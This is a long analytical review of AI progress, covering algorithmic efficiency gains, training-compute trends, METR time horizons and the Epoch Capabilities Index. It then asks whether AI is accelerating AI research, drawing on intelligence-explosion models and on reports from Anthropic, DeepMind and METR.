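In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most components changed this by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the models 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

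Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grows with the amount of training. In the experiments it rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold comes from the discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. All the other changes add 2.6-fold, which gives

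352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

On a logarithmic scale, two changes thus account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

On the maximum subarray problem, Kadane's method is a thousand times faster than an n² method for 1,000 numbers and a million times faster for a million numbers, although neither method has changed. In the same way, a developer who trains ever larger Transformers appears to make algorithmic progress every year just by using more computers. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

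These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 figure applies to about 10^22. The estimated total gain was 6,930-fold in earlier versions of the study, and more than 20,000-fold for somewhat larger models. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is well supported, but the size of that advantage in large models is still a rough estimate.

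Better training data also accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge objects to the term for this reason in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. To test the idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

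Patel and Han caution that better designs also made much larger training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, a benefit their experiment doesn't measure. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, which can learn from a bigger and less tidy collection.

Data offers a more direct feedback loop than anything in Sherry and Thompson's survey, because existing models can produce training text for new ones. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT. Imitation reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability, but does not by itself produce a model better than the original.

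### Does software progress follow hardware?

Algorithms and hardware contributed similar gains in the domains Grace studied, which gives some support to Vinding's view that progress in software largely depends on hardware. Hanson suggests in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, most of which researchers can't try until computers are fast enough. AlexNet fits this well, since neural networks were already decades old when it appeared in 2012.

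Hanson also used this explanation to predict that algorithms that divide work among many processors would keep improving at the old rate, while step-by-step algorithms would improve more slowly. He reasoned that the number of processors was still growing, but individual processors had stopped getting much faster. The rise of neural networks on graphics chips is consistent with the first prediction. Sherry and Thompson's data fit the second poorly, because exact algorithms began to improve less often after the 1970s, well before gains in processor speed slowed. Kadane also found a better method without needing a faster computer. For exact algorithms, mathematical limits and the supply of ideas seem to have mattered more than hardware.

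Vinding's claim fits language models much better, at least for their design. If most of the measured gain comes from using Transformers at larger scale, the gain should stop when training runs stop growing. But higher spending has kept them growing, and the computation used for the largest has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The slowdown in processors therefore gave no reason to expect algorithmic progress in AI to slow too.

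With a fixed amount of computation, progress would probably be slower but would not stop. Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, a doubling about every eight years. Patel and Han kept the scale fixed and found a combined gain from better algorithms and better data of 1.57-fold a year, a doubling every 18 months. Much of that gain came from selecting better text from the same large archive of web pages, which can't keep producing improvements indefinitely. Further gains of this kind would have to come from new data, including text written by AI models, and Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

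## The growth of AI training and AI capabilities since 2010

Much of the efficiency gain in language models depended on ever larger training runs, which began growing faster around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation went into training 123 notable AI systems since the 1950s. The amount doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, about as fast as chips improved, and then about every six months. For leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates growth of fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold.

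| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Logarithmic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5-fold | 0.42 |
| From about 2010 | 6 months | 4-fold | 1.39 |
| Language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 1.61 |

Training computation has doubled every six months for sixteen years, or 32 times in total. That would have taken 53 years at the pre-2010 rate, so training computation is now roughly 37 years ahead of its earlier trend. The lead built up gradually through faster growth, and no single training run accounts for much of it.

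Vinding's remark that this growth had apparently stopped after 2018 had some basis. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly as many as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took in 2017. Growth then resumed, though more slowly than the doubling every 3.4 months that OpenAI had estimated in 2018 for the largest runs. Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

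### How much came from spending

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year, and that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. That is faster than the 30 percent a year it estimated in 2024. The two rates cover different periods, but together they give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

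Some of the extra money pays for using the same chips longer. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to stop lengthening at about nine months, because a developer who waits can start a shorter run with better chips and methods. If nothing else made up for this, growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

The supply of chips is another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. If sales keep growing at that rate while the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, each year's largest run will need a share of the world's AI chips about 40 percent larger than the last, even after accounting for longer training. Growth in training computation has had one large acceleration, around 2010, and recent figures are better evidence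 of a slowdown than of another acceleration.

### METR's time horizons

More computation doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in ability, and ability has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures it by the length of the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

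P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b says how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

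METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The logarithmic growth rate has thus risen from about 1.2 to 2.3 a year.

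### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't depend on human working times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The model behind it resembles those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. A model of ability θ gets a question of difficulty d right with probability

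1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives each model an ability score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning model". Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

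Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real break. It used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

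For three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

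### How far ahead of the old trend

The time horizon doubled 4.75 times in the 20 months to November 2026, from 1 hour to 27 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, this would have taken 33 months, so the horizon gained about 13 months on the old trend over this period. The total lead is larger if the faster growth started earlier.

| Measure | Old rate | New rate | Start of new rate | Lead by November 2026 |
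|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from 1 to 27 hours | doubling in 7 months | doubling in 4.2 months | March 2025 | 1.1 years |
| Time horizon, at METR's latest rate | doubling in 7 months | doubling in 3.6 months | January 2024 | 2.7 years |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 | 2.9 years |

The last row leaves out the one-time jump, which would add to the lead. But developers put most of their effort into reasoning models after 2024, so the old approach might have improved faster than 6 points a year if they had stayed with it.

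None of this is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a ten-year lead over the old trend. But a ten-year lead in the time horizon would take 17 extra doublings. The best model would have needed a horizon of about a million hours, or 500 years of full-time work, which nobody could have measured. The rate at which the lead is growing is more informative. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven, AI gains almost a year on the old trend each year.

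### Why single benchmarks exaggerate jumps

Scores on individual tests often change much more dramatically. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI model into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by acting. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

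That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent, so about 30 points depended on the software around the model. A rise from under 1 percent to 70 in eight months is still very fast, but the score exaggerates how abruptly the ability behind it changed. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every quarter, on a test whose questions are all equally difficult. With a gain of 1.5 units a quarter and a set to 1 in the formula above, the scores are

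| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Score (percent) | 1 | 5 | 18 | 50 | 82 | 95 |

The score rises by 4 points in one quarter and by 32 in another, although progress is perfectly steady.

Test designers also look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so scores on a new benchmark usually start near zero, and developers then have a reason to work on that weakness. ARC-AGI-3 has no results from before 2026, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. An index that combines many tests avoids some of these problems, because scores on new tests are still low when scores on others are near the maximum.

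### The dispute over emergent abilities

A related argument is that if useful abilities can appear without warning as models get larger, dangerous ones could too. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

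In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the apparently sudden jumps in ability as models grow are largely due to how tests are scored. In one large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each right with the same independent probability, raising that probability from 80 to 95 percent raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 11 to 60 percent.

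| Accuracy on each part (percent) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct (percent) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 11 | 35 | 60 |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like a sudden gain in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, most of the apparent jump disappeared. They also found that small models did better than chance once the test had enough questions to detect it.

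Wei answered that the strict score is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Later experiments also suggest that scoring can't explain everything. Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the score gave credit for partial progress.

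Both sides can be right about different things. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if forecasters know in advance which measure to use and at what level an ability becomes useful. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that forecasting is difficult even for multiple-choice tests, because the score depends on how much probability a model gives to each particular wrong answer. But none of these jumps was sudden in calendar time. If training computation grows fivefold a year, an ability that needs a tenfold increase to go from absent to reliable takes about 17 months to do so.

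The choice of scale affects time horizons too. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI models may have a roughly constant chance of failing during each hour of a task, as measured in human time. If so, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of getting through each hour's work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 97.5 percent chance (0.5^(1/27)). The horizon grows 27-fold, while the hourly success rate less than doubles. The horizon determines how much work an AI can do without help, but its exponential growth doesn't mean that something inside the models is growing at the same rate.

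### Could the bend come from the measurements?

METR has changed its tasks more than once. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
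|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The upper right figure combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models.) The choice of tasks clearly matters, but even with the old tasks, horizons grew much faster after 2024 than over the whole period. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with a historical 210.

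The estimates for the strongest models are much less reliable than the trend. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them. METR estimated how long the others would take, and later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

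Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the November tasks are harder. Joining results from different task sets can make progress appear to slow down or speed up when it didn't. The 1.1-year lead calculated above has the same weakness.

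*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, while an error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest. The published data can't rule this out.

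Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon across that whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On the January tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was an hour. Part of the growth between these two models must come from this easier range. The growth since then does not, so the later acceleration is more convincing than the trend from 2023 to early 2025.

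### Mostly in programming and mathematics

Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated are mainly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. There is little evidence of acceleration where success is harder to define. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Newer models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is progress, but two rough grades are not enough to tell whether it sped up.

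Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts also mislead about real work in programming and research. Naam compared extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's estimate grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

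Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR measured at most 27 hours in November at 50 percent reliability, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. With b equal to 1, the 80 percent horizon would be about 7 hours. That is still more than 30 times OpenAI's figure, so the objection to using time horizons as a guide to everyday work still holds. It is a weaker objection to the bend, because four months of internal data are too few to outweigh a trend that covers several years.

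### One break or continuous acceleration?

An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The later acceleration could be a one-time shift to faster exponential growth, or the start of growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The shrinking doubling times in the January table don't show which, because a trend that starts in 2024 will be steeper than one that starts in 2019 in either case.

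Constant and shrinking doubling times also produce similar horizons at first. If a horizon of 27 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it will be about 390 hours after one year and 37,000 after two. The difference after one year is smaller than the uncertainty about the horizon of a single model today.

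So far the evidence favours a break in 2024. Epoch AI's two straight lines predicted best, though several steepening curves did nearly as well. Its index has since risen in a straight line, still at 14 points a year in November 2026. METR's doubling time has not shortened either. For models since 2024, it was 89 days in January and later 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The break can't be dated to the month, because several things changed at about the same time. Developers began to train models much more on problems with checkable answers, and to let them use far more computation for each answer.

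Progress may have sped up again since then, inside one company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, in October 2026 and concluded that their capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

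A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the published chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but if there was both a jump and a smaller change of slope, some of the apparent doubling in pace would be a one-time gain from a larger model.

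## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before could be the first sign of a feedback loop, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude to build the next Claude. AI research also comes closer than chip design ever did to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which engineers run on the chips they design. A better training method is software, so researchers can use it without first building a factory. But better tools can speed up research without starting a loop that keeps accelerating. Whether such a loop starts depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

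### When a research loop accelerates

Let A be software efficiency, or how much an AI developer gets out of a given amount of computation, and let R be research effort. A common model sets the growth rate of A to

cR^a A^(−b)

where c is a constant, and a and b are the λ and β of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the effect of extra effort, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes cA^(a−b). It increases only if r = a/b is above 1. Since p in the feedback equation equals 1 + a − b, r is above 1 exactly when p is.

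Suppose a is 0.7. Doubling the research effort then multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 (2^0.7). If b is 1, r is 0.7. Each doubling of A makes ideas harder to find, which halves the growth rate, and adds research, which multiplies it by 1.62. Together these leave the growth rate at 0.81 times its previous level. If b is 0.5, r is 1.4. The greater difficulty of finding ideas then multiplies the growth rate by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so with the extra research the growth rate rises 15 percent with each doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

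| r | p | First five doublings (months) | Ten doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 30 years | growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years | infinite after 7.7 years |

Even an r of 1.4 does not produce a sudden takeoff in the table. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, therefore adds a second parameter, the initial speed-up when AI takes over all of the research. If progress at first becomes eight times as fast, every time in the table is divided by eight. With r at 1.4, ten doublings then take less than nine months. With r at 0.7, each doubling is slower than the last, but the first five still take only a year, so a loop that is bound to fizzle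 out could first produce several years' worth of progress.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period before AI did much of the work. If efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate while effort (R) also grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty, which happens when A grows r times as fast as R. For example, if the logarithmic growth rates are 0.6 for efficiency and 0.5 for effort, r is 1.2.

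Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence. But the uncertainty is very large, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a range that includes values above and below 1. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, which is slightly too low for acceleration.

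*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that r could be high enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a model that allows values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. It acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the two papers do not add much independent evidence.

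The data for both parts of the ratio are poor. Ho's range for recent algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, with a best guess of tenfold. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) at the best guess, 0.6 at the bottom of the range and 3.6 at the top. Effort is also hard to measure, because developers rarely publish how many people work on which problem, and a count of researchers misses the growth in the computers they use. If that growth caused part of the past progress, attributing all of it to researchers makes r look too high for a future in which the number of chips is fixed.

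A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one of its central estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers would mistake the model's formality for evidence. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but the model is still useful for showing which quantities matter.

### Whether experiments need too much computation

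So far, R has meant thinking alone. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster doesn't get a thousand times as many chips. Whether this blocks the loop depends on how easily researchers can replace computation with thought, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much total research effort grows if thinking increases and computation stays fixed, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

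| Increase in thinking | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 100-fold | 35-fold | 10-fold | 2.0-fold | none |
| 1,000-fold | 330-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold | none |

If σ is above 1, research effort can grow without limit, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, effort grows only with the square root of thinking in this example, so r must exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If σ is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

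Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If developers responded by buying much more computation per employee, computation and researchers are good substitutes. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave σ = 2.58, which would allow the feedback loop to run.

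But larger models may also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

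The two results point in opposite directions, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees, and filled gaps in the wage data from sources such as job advertisements. They had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate more than the first, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

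The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to worry about this bottleneck. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks was much larger at scale, so researchers who tested only small models would have underestimated it. But the advantage already grew visibly within their small experiments, and a careful researcher could have extrapolated from that trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that the limited data suggest the loop would fail if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to.

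Training time is another possible limit. If a new model takes at least three months to train, a developer can complete at most four in a row each year, however fast the research goes. Eth and Davidson consider both limits and argue that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. Developers could, for instance, improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies a further possible limit, a shortage of human labour if AI can do only some parts of research.

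Tadepalli focuses on this last problem and leaves out experiments and training. In his model, research consists of many tasks that must all be done, and some still need people. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most ten times faster. Making the AI cheaper to run doesn't raise this limit. Growth can continue only if better AI also takes over more of the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Forecasts based on r alone miss this because they assume that AI already does everything.

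### What the laboratories report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers this as one of three measures outsiders could use to follow AI development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

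The 26 percent is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise it. Claude's assessment of its own contribution is also a weak basis for a precise figure, though error is unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent.

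Leading a task doesn't require good judgment about what to research next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic test of this judgment. Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from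 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. AP (2026) made a broader claim than METR, reporting that Anthropic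 was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and its link to other abilities is uncertain.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The guess rests largely on interviews and confidential data, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

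If these figures are right, they allow a rough estimate of p. Suppose efficiency rose tenfold in a year, as in Ho's best guess, while AI raised the growth rate 1.7-fold. If feedback caused the whole increase in the growth rate, 10^(p−1) equals 1.7, so p is about 1.23. Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold gives values of p from 1.77 down to 1.14. All of these values are above 1, but they don't show that feedback exists, because the calculation assumes it. Researchers switching to AI agents for the first time would produce the same rise in the growth rate.

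Anthropic explained an earlier bend differently. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's unusually high scores, considers two other causes, a larger training run and tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It puts the training run at about 10^27 operations, which is a guess. That is close to the industry's long-run trend, so size explains the jump only if Anthropic's previous models were below the trend. These accounts are compatible with METR's, since METR also thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, and AI could have become more important afterwards.

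Google DeepMind found no comparable speed-up. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, although some components are becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

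A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, was more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Conditions may have changed since the October report, or AI may have helped with many steps without shortening the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight because it refers to measurements, while the interview gave no figure that outsiders could compare with them.

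### Trials and surveys of developers

A controlled trial can measure the effect of AI on individual work much better than a company's overall record. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Across the 246 tasks, those where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer than those where it wasn't, with a confidence interval from 2 to 40 percent. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

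That result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a much less useful measure. METR concluded that the newer tools do speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest.

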